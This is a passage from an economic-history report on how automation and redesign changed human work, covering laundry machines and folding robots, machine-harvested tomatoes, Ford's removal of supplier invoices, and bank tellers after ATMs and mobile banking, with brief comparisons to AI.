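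Her results mostly support Cowan for the period before 1965. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century*, housewives without paid jobs spent only about six fewer hours a week on housework in 1965 than in 1900. Changes in the number and ages of their children and in the women's education could account for the whole decline. Electricity, running water and washing machines probably made the work less tiring and let households get more done, but they had little effect on the hours.

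Women aged 18 to 64 did 18 fewer hours of housework a week in 2005 than in 1900, but men did about 13 more, so an average woman and an average man together saved only about five hours. Part of the fall for women came from paid work. The share of married women who were in the labor force rose from 24.8 percent in 1950 to 50.1 percent in 1980. If a job cuts a woman's housework from 50–60 hours a week to 35, that rise would lower the average for married women by four to six hours even if appliances didn't change. Cowan thinks women took jobs mainly because they needed the money, but that appliances, by removing the heaviest labor, let them do both paid work and housework without ruining their health.

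The washing machine did save labor, but families used the savings to have cleaner clothes. Someone content with the laundry standards of 1925 could have met them in a fraction of the time. Labor per pound of washing is therefore a better measure of how much human work the process requires than total hours. Total hours could be similarly misleading in a growing AI industry if each data center needed fewer people but there were many more data centers.

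### Why sorting, loading and folding stayed with people

Agitation works because it treats all the clothes alike, whereas folding depends on what each garment is, which way round it is and where its sleeves are. A shirt may be inside out or tangled in a towel, and lifting one corner moves the rest of it. Michigan Public (2022) describes how hard it is to tell where the underwear stops and the towel begins in a messy pile. Sorting and loading raise some of the same problems, because a machine has to tell the pieces apart and pull them out of the heap.

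People also had little reason to pay for a solution. Loading a washer takes a minute or two, and nobody earns a wage for it at home. Colorfast dyes have made sorting less important, and people can hang some clothes instead of folding them, but some sorting and folding remain.

Inventors have tried to build an appliance that folds laundry. A Japanese company offered a machine called Laundroid for $16,000 and filed for bankruptcy in 2019. FoldiMate appeared several times at the CES electronics show but never reached customers. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026), a Chinese report on laundry robots, attributes such failures to high costs and poor reliability.

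Industrial laundries got further because they handle large numbers of identical items. They already had machines that could fold a towel, but the harder step of getting a single flat towel out of a heap still needed a person. CSIRO's *A 300 tonne challenge for the AI industry* describes a robot that does this step at an Australian commercial laundry, where the temperature can reach 50 degrees Celsius. The robot picks a freshly washed towel out of a hopper, shakes it out, flattens it and feeds it into a folding machine.

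### Robots that fold laundry

General-purpose robots now use cameras and grippers to fold ordinary clothes much as a person would, and they have improved quickly. Epoch AI's early 2026 review, *Where autonomy works*, judged that basic folding worked in the laboratory but that no company had yet deployed a robot commercially for the full range of ordinary clothes. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported success with 95 percent of T-shirts and shorts, but only 75 percent of harder items such as jeans. An inside-out T-shirt took about twenty times as long as it would take a person. Uniform items were much easier. A robot from Dyna Robotics had folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, 99 percent of them acceptably.

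By July the results for clothes were much better. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) describes 785 attempts by Memo, a mobile home robot, to fold a crumpled garment from a pile or basket and add it to a stack, without help and in a room it had not seen before. Memo succeeded 99.1 percent of the time. Reviewers gave the folds an average of 4.72 out of 5 stars, taking off one star for each type of fault, such as edges more than two inches out of line. The median time was 2 minutes 13 seconds, which is slow. The test did not include socks, bras or underwear, though Sunday had already shown an earlier version of the system finding pairs of socks in a pile and balling them up.

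An experiment in the same post shows that the improvement came from training on recorded human activity. Sunday's engineers trained versions of the model on different amounts of these recordings, then gave each the same final training on folding. With no recordings, the robot succeeded in 96 percent of trials in settings like those of its final training, but in only 14 percent in new ones. With about an eighth of the recordings, success in new settings rose to 90 percent, and with all of them it reached 100 percent, in 50 trials. The robot had learned to cope with differences between bedrooms, as Waymo's cars did with ordinary streets, so nobody had to make the bedrooms more alike.

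That autumn, Memo moved into 20 homes and folded 1,860 garments in 121 sessions over several weeks. No hardware failed, and 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that the robot worked without remote control 99.8 percent of the time. At the average speed in the July test, folding that many garments would take about 72 hours, so people would have controlled the robot for less than nine minutes. The 99.8 percent figure does not measure how many garments were badly folded.

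Robots in commercial laundries are starting to approach human output. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, describes a robot from the French company Gobano that folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5 percent success rate. It worked at 68 percent of a person's rate, so in that shift it folded about as many towels as a person could in twelve hours.

Homes are still harder for robots. Most robots avoid part of the difficulty by staying in one place, but this adds a human step because a person has to bring them the clothes. In October, the roboticist Wai-keung Fung wrote in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot could yet reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to hanging, folding and ironing them. Companies are working on the remaining steps, and one new robot can load washers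 as well as fold towels, according to ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026).

Some home robots also rely on hidden labor. 1X's humanoid robot, Neo, has done chores while a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. Someone outside the house then does the folding and still has to judge where the sleeves are. Price is another barrier. PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) lists Weave's Isaac 1 at $7,999, or $449 a month, and Neo at $20,000. Few families would pay that just to avoid folding, so the makers are adding other chores.

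Designers found a way around scrubbing and wringing by 1938. Folding had to wait almost ninety years longer, until robots could do something close to what people do. For a home with a washer, a dryer and easy-care clothes, compared with washing by hand, the tally is:

| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Automated | Turning the crank of the early washers; folding, so far only in some commercial laundries and a small number of homes |
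| Simplified | Scrubbing, which gave way to agitation and detergent; wringing, which gave way to spinning; drying on a line, which gave way to tumbling in hot air; heating water over a fire, which gave way to a water heater |
| Eliminated | Carrying water; most ironing |
| Relocated | Sorting and folding, from laundresses and commercial laundries back to the household |
| New human steps | Loading and unloading the machines, adding detergent, cleaning filters, repairs; with a folding robot, bringing it the clothes and occasionally controlling it remotely |

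## Tomatoes bred for machine harvest

No-iron shirts reduced ironing because manufacturers changed the cloth, not the iron. Plant breeders at the University of California, Davis, similarly changed the *workpiece*, the thing that a process handles, by breeding tomatoes that a fairly rough machine could pick. These were processing tomatoes, which canneries turn into paste, sauce and ketchup. In 1960 people picked the whole California crop by hand, and by 1970 machines harvested all of it.

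### Picking by hand

Traditional tomato vines keep flowering and setting fruit, so they carry ripe and green tomatoes at the same time. Pickers went through each field three to six times, taking only the ripe fruit (Runsten and LeVeen, 1981, *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture*). They had to find the tomatoes among the leaves, judge their color, pull them off without crushing them and leave the vine fit for the next picking. They put the fruit in wooden boxes that held about 50 pounds. *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California* (Miyao and Hartsough, 2010) estimates that harvesting 75 tons in a day took 30 efficient workers, or about 100 boxes each.

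A machine that picked tomatoes the way people did would have needed good vision and a gentle grip, and nobody could build one in 1950. A simpler machine could strip the whole plant in one pass, but on an ordinary vine it would have picked many green tomatoes, crushed many of the ripe ones and destroyed the plant before the rest of its fruit could ripen.

### Changing the plant and the machine together

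Jack Hanna, a vegetable breeder at Davis, began work on a tomato that machines could harvest in the early 1940s and at first kept the idea largely to himself. According to Soundings' *Revolution in the Tomato Industry*, he tested tomatoes by throwing them onto the road, then bred from the plants whose fruit survived. In 1949 he began working with Coby Lorenzen, an engineer who knew nothing about tomatoes.

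Besides bearing firm fruit, the plant had to be small and bushy, ripen its fruit all at once and release it easily. Hanna wanted oblong tomatoes because round ones would roll back down a sloping conveyor. The variety he eventually chose became known as the "square tomato".

*Developmental Pathways Are Blueprints for Designing Successful Crops* explains how a gene called *self-pruning* produces the bushy shape. The main stem of a tomato plant grows about ten leaves and ends in a flower. A side bud then continues the stem, growing a few leaves and ending in another flower, and in a vine this can repeat indefinitely. In plants with the recessive form of the gene, each new section has fewer leaves than the last, until growth stops. The plant becomes a compact bush, and its fruit ripens over a shorter period.

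This change mattered most because it removed the need for a second pass. Once nearly all the fruit ripened together, nobody had to keep the plant alive, so the harvester could cut it off at the ground. The machine lifted the cut plants into a shaker, dropped the vines back on the field and carried the tomatoes away on conveyors.

Separating the fruit from the vine was the hardest part of the engineering. Lorenzen and Hanna tried fifteen methods over ten years, including combing, clawing and spinning. Another engineer, Steven Sluka, solved the problem in the late 1950s with a version of the "straw walkers" that separate grain from straw in a combine harvester.

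Until then the trials mostly produced crushed tomatoes. De la Peña (2013) describes how the two men traveled to test fields at El Centro each year and worked out on the long drive home what to change in both the plant and the machine. Hanna learned to look at a plant "mechanically", putting the fruit's ability to survive the harvester ahead of its flavor and appearance. The Blackwelder company showed the first commercial harvester to some two thousand spectators in September 1960. Hanna released the successful tomato, VF-145, in 1961, after going through about two thousand lines.

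### Adoption and the end of the bracero program

Growers bought 25 harvesters in 1961 but showed little interest for the next three years. Runsten and LeVeen give the share of the crop that machines harvested, together with the seasonal harvest labor for every thousand tons:

| Year | Share harvested by machine | Worker-weeks per 1,000 tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.5% | 158 |
| 1962 | 1.3% | 125 |
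| 1963 | 1.3% | 125 |
| 1964 | 3.5% | 126 |
| 1965 | 20% | 108 |
| 1966 | 70% | 92 |
| 1967 | 80% | 78 |
| 1968 | 92% | 60 |
| 1969 | 98% | 54 |
| 1970 | 100% | 46 |

The change after 1964 had more to do with the supply of labor than with the machine itself. Since 1942 the *bracero program* had brought Mexican men to American farms on temporary contracts, and in its last years they made up 80 to 90 percent of California's tomato harvesters at the peak of the season. The program ended in 1964. Farmers were surprised, even though Congress had debated ending it for several years, according to the Center for Immigration Studies (2024). Wages for the tomato harvest rose 26 percent between 1964 and 1965.

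At a 1969 meeting that Sims introduced in *Introduction to the Symposium*, Roy Bainer, the dean of engineering at Davis, said that California would almost certainly still be picking tomatoes by hand if labor had been plentiful. He added that engineers had also built prototype harvesters for lettuce and asparagus, but growers had not adopted them because they could still find enough workers. Evidence from farming more generally supports him. NBER's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017) summarizes a study by Clemens, Lewis and Postel, which found that employers responded to the end of the program mainly with labor-saving technology, and that domestic farm workers gained little in pay or jobs.

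But not every grower mechanized after losing the braceros. Runsten and LeVeen describe how strawberry growers turned their workers into sharecroppers, while the white asparagus business moved to Mexico. Tomato growers could mechanize because Hanna had started breeding tomatoes for machine harvest about twenty years earlier. Even so, the fruit was so soft and ripened so unevenly that losses remained large until after 1970.

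Growers also needed the canneries' agreement to switch to VF-145, because canneries bought almost all the tomatoes under contracts that specified the seed. The canneries had to rebuild their receiving areas for bulk loads, wash and sort more fruit, and cope with more variable quality. Once the big ones accepted machine-picked tomatoes, some bought harvesters and leased them to growers. They also stopped paying extra for hand-picked fruit, according to UC Davis' *Tomato Harvester*.

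Growers had to learn to farm for a single harvest, with flat fields, steady irrigation, few weeds and carefully timed planting. The machines broke down often and cost at least $50,000 by de la Peña's account. Each could harvest about 100 acres in a season, but about 65 percent of growers had fewer than 100 acres of tomatoes in 1964. Most farmers who grew tomatoes in 1960 had stopped by 1967.

### The people riding on the harvester

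The first harvesters still needed a lot of labor. In *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting*, Huffman (2012) reports that harvest labor fell from 5.3 hours a ton by hand to 2.9 hours with the early machines. He calls this a 60 percent reduction, but his figures give 45 percent. The worker-weeks in the table are roughly consistent with his figures. Assuming a 40-hour week, labor fell from about five hours a ton in 1964 to less than two by 1970, when the machines and plants were better.

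Most of the remaining labor was sorting. A dozen or more people stood on each harvester and picked out green or moldy tomatoes, clods of earth and the occasional snake. This human step was new, but it was easier than picking because the sorters worked in the shade and saw the fruit spread out on a moving belt, while pickers had to stoop and look behind leaves to judge each tomato on the vine.

Moving the fruit onto a belt also made the judgment much easier to automate. In the mid-1970s manufacturers added electronic sorters, which check each tomato's color and use jets of air to separate the ripe fruit from the rest. A strike in 1974 had just raised wages by 50 cents an hour. Machines with these sorters handled 19 percent of the crop in 1976, about 35 percent in 1977 and virtually all of it by 1981. Runsten and LeVeen cite an estimate that 12,000 to 14,000 jobs were lost.

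A modern harvester carries two to four sorters, and Huffman puts harvest labor at 0.4 hours a ton, 92 percent below hand picking. The first crews harvested 75 tons in a ten-hour day. Miyao and Hartsough say that a machine now averages 25 tons an hour over the season and can exceed 75 under ideal conditions. But the last few sorters have remained for decades, so even this very successful redesign has not removed people from the harvest entirely.

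### Who gained and who lost

The harvester cut growers' costs by $5.41 to $7.47 a ton after allowing for the price of the machine, according to figures Runsten and LeVeen take from a study by two economists. Machines harvested roughly 4.5 million tons in 1968, so the saving that year would be $24 million to $34 million. Part of the saving came from paying sorters, about 80 percent of them women, 15 to 25 cents an hour less than pickers.

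*Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* (Schmitz and Seckler, 1970) estimated that society's gross return on the research and development was around 1,000 percent, before subtracting the wages that displaced workers lost. It found that the return would still have been highly favorable if those workers had been compensated in full. They received no compensation, and unlike the West Coast longshoremen, the pickers had no organization to demand it.

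It is hard to say how many people the machine put out of work. The harvest employed 50,000 people in 1964 and 18,000 in 1972, but most of the 50,000 were braceros, who would have lost their jobs anyway when the program ended. The machine mainly removed jobs that other workers could have taken after the braceros left, although some of those jobs might have gone to Mexico if canners had moved there. One study found that canning, transport and related industries added roughly as many jobs as the harvest lost, but Runsten and LeVeen doubt that many former pickers got them.

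In 1979, opponents sued the University of California for using public money to develop the harvester. They argued that the machine had put people out of work and benefited only large producers, according to Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*.

Total labor is again a poor guide to labor per ton, because output grew so much. Harvest work in California fell from about 379,000 worker-weeks in 1964 to 155,000 in 1970, then rose to 253,000 in 1975 as the crop more than doubled. Labor per ton was 72 percent lower in 1975 than in 1964.

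### Crops that people still pick

A few bruises or an odd shape don't matter much in a tomato that a cannery will crush, but they do matter to a shopper choosing one for a salad. Huffman finds this difference across many crops. Machines harvest a large share of Michigan's tart cherries and California's wine grapes, and they pick raspberries and blueberries for processing, but most machines for fresh fruit were still experimental when he wrote.

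Strawberries are especially difficult to harvest by machine because they bruise easily, grow close to the ground and ripen a few at a time. In 2012 picking them by hand cost about $615 a ton, compared with $28 a ton for harvesting California's processing tomatoes by machine. Some growers use equipment that helps the pickers without replacing them. Choices (2004) describes one such machine in Ventura County that cut working time by a third or more.

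Whether machines can harvest a crop depends on the plant as well as on buyers' willingness to accept a changed product. Juice factories could tolerate some damage to Florida's oranges, but machines never harvested more than about 7 percent of the acreage. Ripe oranges cling to the branch, and shaking them off can injure a tree that has to bear fruit for years. Late-season Valencia trees also carry next year's young oranges alongside the ripe ones. A tomato plant lives for one season, so the harvester can destroy it. Machines dig potatoes for shops as well as factories because the potatoes are tough enough to survive it.

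Breeding may also extend machine harvest to more crops. Some wild tomatoes have no joint in the fruit stalk, so the fruit can come away at harvest without a piece of stem that might pierce other fruit. *The Potential of NGTs to Overcome Constraints in Plant Breeding* explains that conventional breeders failed to put this trait into fresh-market tomatoes without also bringing in ugly fruit shapes. The gene sits in a part of the chromosome where neighboring genes are nearly always inherited together. Researchers have since produced the trait directly with gene editing, but a fresh tomato would still have to survive the machine and taste good enough to sell.

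### Picking robots

Robots offer a way to harvest fresh fruit without changing the fruit. They have to find each ripe fruit, reach it and remove it without damaging the plant or the unripe fruit, which the tomato harvester did not have to do. UC ANR's article *What it Takes to Successfully Introduce Mechanization of Harvest* warned California berry growers against waiting for a machine that picks like a person in existing field layouts, and reported finding no precedent for one.

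Companies such as Dogtooth Technologies and Organifarms have built strawberry robots anyway, and many of these machines never touch the berry. Their main weakness is speed. Choices' *Balancing Challenges of Scale and Scope Economies*, which draws on company information from 2024, reports that most sources find that people are much faster and can pick more. Speed matters because growers have to respond quickly when prices change during the season.

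People still pick most fresh strawberries in 2026, but robot picking speeds from 2024 may already be out of date. Laundry-folding robots, which also handle soft objects that partly hide one another, improved greatly within a year. But a home robot can spend two minutes on a shirt, while a strawberry robot that slow would leave most of the field to rot. Growers can help by raising the plants on gutters at table height, so the berries hang clear of the leaves. This is enveloping in Floridi's sense, and it makes picking much easier for a robot than it is in an ordinary field.

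For California's processing tomatoes, compared with picking by hand, the tally is:

| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Automated | Judging ripeness by color, once the fruit was on a belt |
| Simplified | Pulling off tomatoes one at a time, which gave way to cutting and shaking the whole plant; filling and lifting boxes, which gave way to conveyors and bulk bins |
| Eliminated | Repeated passes through the field; searching for fruit among the leaves; keeping the vine intact for the next picking |
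| Relocated | Some washing and sorting, to the canneries |
| New human steps | Sorting on the harvester, now with two to four people per machine; driving and repairing the harvester; preparing fields for a single harvest |

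## Ford's invoices and bank branches

Some office work exists only because of how a company arranges its paperwork. In the early 1980s Ford employed more than 500 people in North America to pay its suppliers, and they spent most of their time finding out why three documents didn't match. Ford removed much of this work by eliminating one of the documents. Banks reduced their tellers' work in two stages, first with cash machines and later with phone apps that made most trips to the bank unnecessary.

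### Paying without an invoice

*Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate* (Hammer, 1990) made the Ford case famous. Michael Hammer, a computer scientist who had left MIT to become a consultant, argued that companies were getting poor results from computers because they used them to speed up procedures designed for paper.

Under Ford's old procedure, the purchasing department sent a copy of each order to accounts payable. When the goods arrived, the receiving staff sent a record of the delivery, and the supplier sent an invoice. A clerk then compared 14 items across the three documents, and Ford paid if they all matched. Otherwise, a clerk held up the payment, looked into the discrepancy and produced more documents.

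Ford's managers first planned to streamline this procedure and buy new computer systems, which they expected to cut the staff by about 20 percent, to 400. Then they looked at Mazda, a Japanese carmaker in which Ford owned a stake, and found that its accounts payable office had five people. Even after adjusting for Mazda's much smaller size, Ford concluded that its own department was five times the size it should be, which implies a target of about 100 people.

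In the new process, a buyer enters each order in a database and sends no copies. When a delivery arrives, a clerk at the receiving dock looks for a matching order. If there is one, the clerk accepts the goods and records them; otherwise, the goods go back to the supplier. The computer compares just three items on the order and the receipt (part number, unit of measure and supplier code) and prepares a check. Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices.

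This worked because the invoice contained little that Ford didn't already know. The order presumably gave the price and the dock clerk's entry gave the quantity, so the computer could calculate the payment. Automating the old procedure would have been much harder, because a machine would have had to read every supplier's invoices and find out who had made the mistake whenever the documents didn't match. Having fewer documents also left fewer chances for a mismatch, and a clerk could catch a wrong delivery while the truck was still at the dock.

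Ford cut staff by 75 percent where it introduced the new process. Later accounts often omit that the figure applied only there. Heaton, in *The Reengineering Is Coming*, says the whole department shrank from 500 people to 125, a larger cut than Hammer reported. Pruijt (1998), in *Multiple personalities*, points out that Ford carried out the project as "total quality management", an earlier management method, and that Hammer and his co-author James Champy later relabeled it as reengineering.

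Mobil's Australian business later got a similar result when it redesigned its purchasing and payments. It already had a modern company-wide software system before the redesign, so computers alone had not removed the work. *How Mobil shed the paper‐work hassle* (2006) reports that the company then got rid of most invoices, wrote 87 percent fewer checks and cut its accounts payable staff by almost 75 percent.

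Hammer's other main example, the insurer Mutual Benefit Life, removed the handovers between people and kept most of the decisions. A policy application had gone through up to 30 steps, 19 people and five departments, and usually took 5 to 25 days. Hardly any of that time was spent working on the application. Another insurer estimated that people worked for 17 minutes on an application that spent 22 days in its offices. Mutual Benefit gave each application to a single case manager, whose computer ran an *expert system*, a program that applies specialists' rules. The average time fell to two to five days, and the case managers could handle more than twice as many applications as the company had before.

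The case managers still called in a senior underwriter or a doctor for difficult applications, but software let people with limited experience decide most of the others. Cotra raises the same kind of change when asking whether the people an AI needs would have to be experts.

### The record of later projects

Companies took up re-engineering quickly. Balachandran's *Business Process Reengineering* cites a 1994 survey in which 69 percent of American companies had a re-engineering project in place. CSC Index, the consulting firm that Champy headed, produced the survey and had an interest in the result.

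In their 1993 book *Reengineering the Corporation*, Hammer and Champy gave what they called an unscientific estimate that 50 to 70 percent of the organizations that tried re-engineering did not get the dramatic results they intended. StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?* traces how this estimate came to be treated as a fact about every kind of organizational change. Hammer complained in 1995 that people had distorted his remark, and wrote that re-engineering had no inherent success or failure rate. In 2011 the management scholar Mark Hughes examined five prominent sources for the 70 percent figure and found no reliable evidence in any of them.

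Hammer and Champy's failure estimate is also weaker evidence against redesign than it seems, because a company that hoped to cut a department by three-quarters and managed a third would count as a failure. A third is still more than Ford expected from its original plan. According to strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering*, studies in the early 1990s established that at least 70 percent of projects had made things worse. That is a much stronger claim than Hammer and Champy's, and the article does not name the studies.

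Getting an organization to adopt the new process was often the hard part. In *Why It's Hard to Redesign Work Processes with AI*, Thomas Davenport, one of the founders of re-engineering, writes that implementing a design takes far more time and effort than drawing it up, because people need new systems and skills and have to change their habits. He says the same of today's AI projects. He adds that several companies in the 1990s claimed to be re-engineering when they were just laying people off.

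Pacific Bell, a telephone company, announced that re-engineering would eliminate 10,000 jobs. Davenport, who was advising the company at the time, told strategy+business he had known that its designs were far too incomplete to show how many people the work would need. Job cuts from those years are therefore poor evidence that the steps had disappeared. The Ford figures are better evidence because Hammer explains which steps went and why, but he picked Ford as a success and had consulting to sell. The case shows that a redesign can remove most of a department's work, but not how often this happens.

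### Cash machines and the teller

Before automated teller machines (ATMs), a bank teller identified the customer, checked the account, counted out money or took it in, and recorded the transaction. The first ATM in the United States opened at a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island in 1969. An ATM reads the account number from a magnetic strip on a card, checks the balance with the bank's central computer, and dispenses the cash. It counts money much as a teller does, but it identifies customers in an easier way, by a card and a code instead of a face and a signature.

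A transaction cost 27 cents at an ATM and $1.07 with a teller, according to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). The number of ATMs per million Americans rose from 31 in 1975 to 1,135 in 2000. Yet the number of tellers grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*.

The economist James Bessen offered the standard explanation in *Toil and Technology* (2015). He reports that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to operate, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers, particularly small businesses, and selling them loans and other services.

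Bessen compares this to weaving in the nineteenth century. Power looms removed 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, but cloth became much cheaper and people bought so much more of it that the number of factory weavers grew.

New urban branches made up for most, but not all, of the lost teller work. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 tellers, while 143 branches with 13 each employ 1,859. By these figures, urban branches would have employed about 7 percent fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988, so any growth in the total number of tellers over those years must have come from elsewhere.

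### When customers stopped coming in

David Oks, who writes a newsletter on economics and technology, argued in March 2026 that economists had ended their account of the cash machine too early. The number of tellers began to fall just as the machine was becoming economists' favorite example of technology that spares jobs. He counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022, a fall of about half in twelve years.

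Oks attributes this to the iPhone, by which he means smartphones and banking apps in general. Cash machines did part of the teller's job inside a branch, but banks still had a use for the remaining tellers as long as customers kept coming in. Apps let customers check a balance, pay a bill or deposit a check at home, which gave them less reason to visit and banks less reason to keep branches open. Commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and have since fallen by nearly 30 percent. Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

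Customer surveys fit this account. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, reports that 36 percent of bank customers banked mainly at branches in 2007, and 9 percent did in 2025. He describes mobile banking as automating the entire trip to the bank. In this report's terms, it eliminated the trip, because nothing travels to the branch in the customer's place.

Other counts show a smaller fall in jobs than Oks's. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* lists 339,200 jobs in 2025, including part-time workers. Compared with Michigan's round figure of 600,000 for 2010, that would be a fall of 43 percent. The sources all show a decline, and 30 to 50 percent seems a safe estimate.

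Including part-time tellers also matters for judging the remark that prompted Oks's essay. Vice President J. D. Vance had said that America has more bank tellers today than when the ATM was created, and Oks replies that it has far fewer. But 339,200 is more than the roughly 300,000 of 1970, so Vance may be right by a small margin, if the two counts are comparable. Teller numbers rose and then fell steeply in between, however, and the American workforce has roughly doubled since 1970.

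### How much the phone explains

Cheaper branches were only one reason banks opened so many. The economist Timothy Taylor, who writes as the Conversable Economist, notes in *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) that many states were relaxing their limits on new branches in the 1980s and 1990s. Autor also mentions this deregulation. In *The Decline of Bank Branching* (2025), Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan describe about forty years in which large banks bought smaller ones and spread into new markets, an expansion they attribute mainly to deregulation.

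If so, the cash machine seems to have harmed tellers more than Bessen's account implies. The number of tellers per urban branch fell by 35 percent as cash machines spread, but a change in the law allowed more branches, which partly obscured the loss. If the number of branches had stayed the same, about a third of urban tellers' jobs would have disappeared by 2004, three years before Apple introduced the iPhone.

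Another possible cause of the later decline is the financial crisis of 2008. Oks answers that banks employed about as many tellers in 2010 as in 2007, and that the decline continued after the banks had recovered. This is stronger evidence against a sudden shock than a slow one. Interest rates stayed very low after the crisis, which reduced the profit banks make by paying depositors less than the market rate. That profit is much of the reason to keep a branch open.

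Narayanan and colleagues get around this problem by comparing branches of the same bank in the same year, so interest rates and the bank's finances were the same for each branch. Banks were more likely to close branches in areas where residents were well educated and owned shares. These people tend to adopt digital banking early, and phone location data showed that they visited branches less often. They were also quicker to move their money for a better rate, which made their deposits less profitable. Many more people then learned to bank from home during the pandemic, and closures sped up.

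This is good evidence that technology influenced which branches closed. The comparison doesn't measure how much of the national decline technology caused, because it excludes anything that affected all of a bank's branches equally. Haendler finds that when mobile networks improved, small banks that had been slow to offer mobile services lost deposits to banks with better ones and closed more branches. Branches per person fell twice as fast in Europe as in the United States, which Narayanan and colleagues link to the faster spread of phone payments in many other countries. In the Netherlands, the number of branches fell by 85 percent.

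It is less clear why the phone mattered so much more than the home computer. Online banking had existed since the 1990s, and one of Oks's readers pointed to a survey showing it was already common in 2005. The phone's camera may be part of the answer, because a customer at a desktop computer could move money between accounts but usually still had to take a paper check to the bank.

Banking by phone also depended on changes in the law. Schickling cites a 2000 federal law that gave electronic signatures the same standing as ink, which let banks open accounts and make loans without the customer coming in. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) credits the Check 21 Act of 2003 with helping to make deposits by phone possible. Container shipping similarly depended on standard sizes and union agreements, as well as on the container itself.

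Adams and Sherlund find in *Where's the Branch?* that the number of bank branches fell by 19 percent between 2014 and 2024, but the average distance to the nearest one rose by less than a third of a mile. Banks seem to have mostly closed branches that had another nearby. Tellers still cash checks, exchange currency and count the money in their drawers at the start and end of each shift. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of tellers to fall another 13 percent by 2035, because fewer people will visit branches and better machines will let each branch operate with fewer tellers. So the older kind of automation is still removing work alongside the newer redesign.

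### Work that moved to suppliers and customers

A company can remove a step from its own payroll by handing it to somebody else. Oks mentions supermarkets, which spread in the 1950s and 1960s as wages rose. Shoppers took over the clerks' job of fetching goods from the shelves, so the work moved but hardly shrank.

Ford's redesign mostly passes this test. Its suppliers had one fewer document to send. Some of them had built their accounts around invoices, and at least one kept printing invoices, threw them away and checked Ford's payments against its own record of the invoices. Ford's other departments took on some of the work. Dock clerks had to learn to use a terminal and decide whether to accept a delivery, and buyers had to make sure each order showed where to send the check. But this was a good deal less work than the accounts payable clerks had been doing, since nobody had to reconstruct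 what had gone wrong weeks earlier.

IBM's purchasing system is harder to classify. CFO (1999) reports that IBM's smaller suppliers, 95 percent of the total, filled in forms on its website, and that software converted these into the same electronic documents that large suppliers sent. The suppliers were now doing IBM's data entry, but presumably they had to write out their bills before, too, and somebody at IBM then had to process the paper. If so, the redesign eliminated the second round of typing, while suppliers still did the first.

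Other projects moved more of the work to customers. In one of Hammer's examples, an electronics manufacturer's customers began to make simple repairs themselves, using spare parts stored on their premises while a specialist told them by telephone what to replace. The manufacturer sent a technician only for complex problems. Simple repairs no longer needed a journey because the customer's employee was already on the site, but a person still had to do them by hand. Bell Atlantic, another telephone company, planned to go further. According to Pruijt, it wanted to give the job of connecting customers to their chosen long-distance carrier first to a team, then to a single worker and finally to the customers themselves, and it expected labor costs to fall by 93 percent. That figure leaves out the customers' time, which Bell Atlantic would not have paid for.

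Bank customers also do some of what tellers did. They enter the amount and account number and photograph the check. But they no longer have to fill in a slip, travel to the branch or wait in line, so most of them probably do less work overall. Customers who deal mainly in cash gain much less, and may have to travel further if their branch closes.

Banks also hired new people. Oks mentions software developers and a large number of customer service staff, and Schickling adds security analysts and engineers who run payment systems. These hires mean that the fall in teller numbers overstates the fall in the human labor banking needs, though neither writer says how many of these jobs there are.

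### What the cash machine left in place

Ford considered both approaches in the same department. Its managers expected a 20 percent cut from better computers and got 75 percent from removing the invoice. The comparison is imperfect because Ford never tested the 20 percent forecast, and the 75 percent applies only where the new process was running. Still, these limitations don't easily explain such a wide gap.

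Cash machines and phones differed less in their effect on bank tellers than the title of Oks's essay suggests. Cash machines coincided with a 35 percent cut in tellers per urban branch between 1988 and 2004, and phones with a fall of 30 to 50 percent in all tellers in the 12 to 15 years after 2010. The main difference is that a branch with a cash machine still needed people to answer questions, deal with odd requests and balance the drawers. When a bank closed a branch because too few customers came, it no longer needed anyone to do those tasks there, even though nobody had automated them. An accurate list in 2005 of the tasks that cash machines couldn't do would therefore have been a poor guide to how many tellers banks would need in 2022.

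Oks overstates the case in concluding that technology displaces workers when it replaces the whole arrangement, but seldom when it automates tasks within the old one. Automating tasks removed a third of the tellers in each urban branch. Whether such a cut reduces total employment depends largely on how much more of the service people want once it is cheaper. Ford had no reason to process more payments just because each one cost less, so saving labor there directly reduced the number of jobs.

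He applies the same idea to AI. He expects modest results while companies fit AI into jobs designed around people, and much larger ones once they organize themselves around AI. He thinks AI will eventually be able to design the new arrangements itself. In August 2026 Schickling judged that AI was still at the cash-machine stage. But the cash machine could do only part of a teller's job, whereas an AI that could do every part of a job could replace people without any redesign.

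Both cases also concern information, which is unusually easy to reroute. Hammer thought that most office procedures existed to make up for a shortage of information, and databases and phones ended that shortage. The physical work changed much less. People still unload parts at Ford's dock and put money in cash machines.

For Ford's payments to suppliers, compared with the three-document process:

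| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Automated | Preparing the check |
| Simplified | Matching 14 items across three documents, which gave way to matching three items across two records |
| Eliminated | Handling invoices; sending copies of orders and receipts to accounts payable; most investigations of mismatches |
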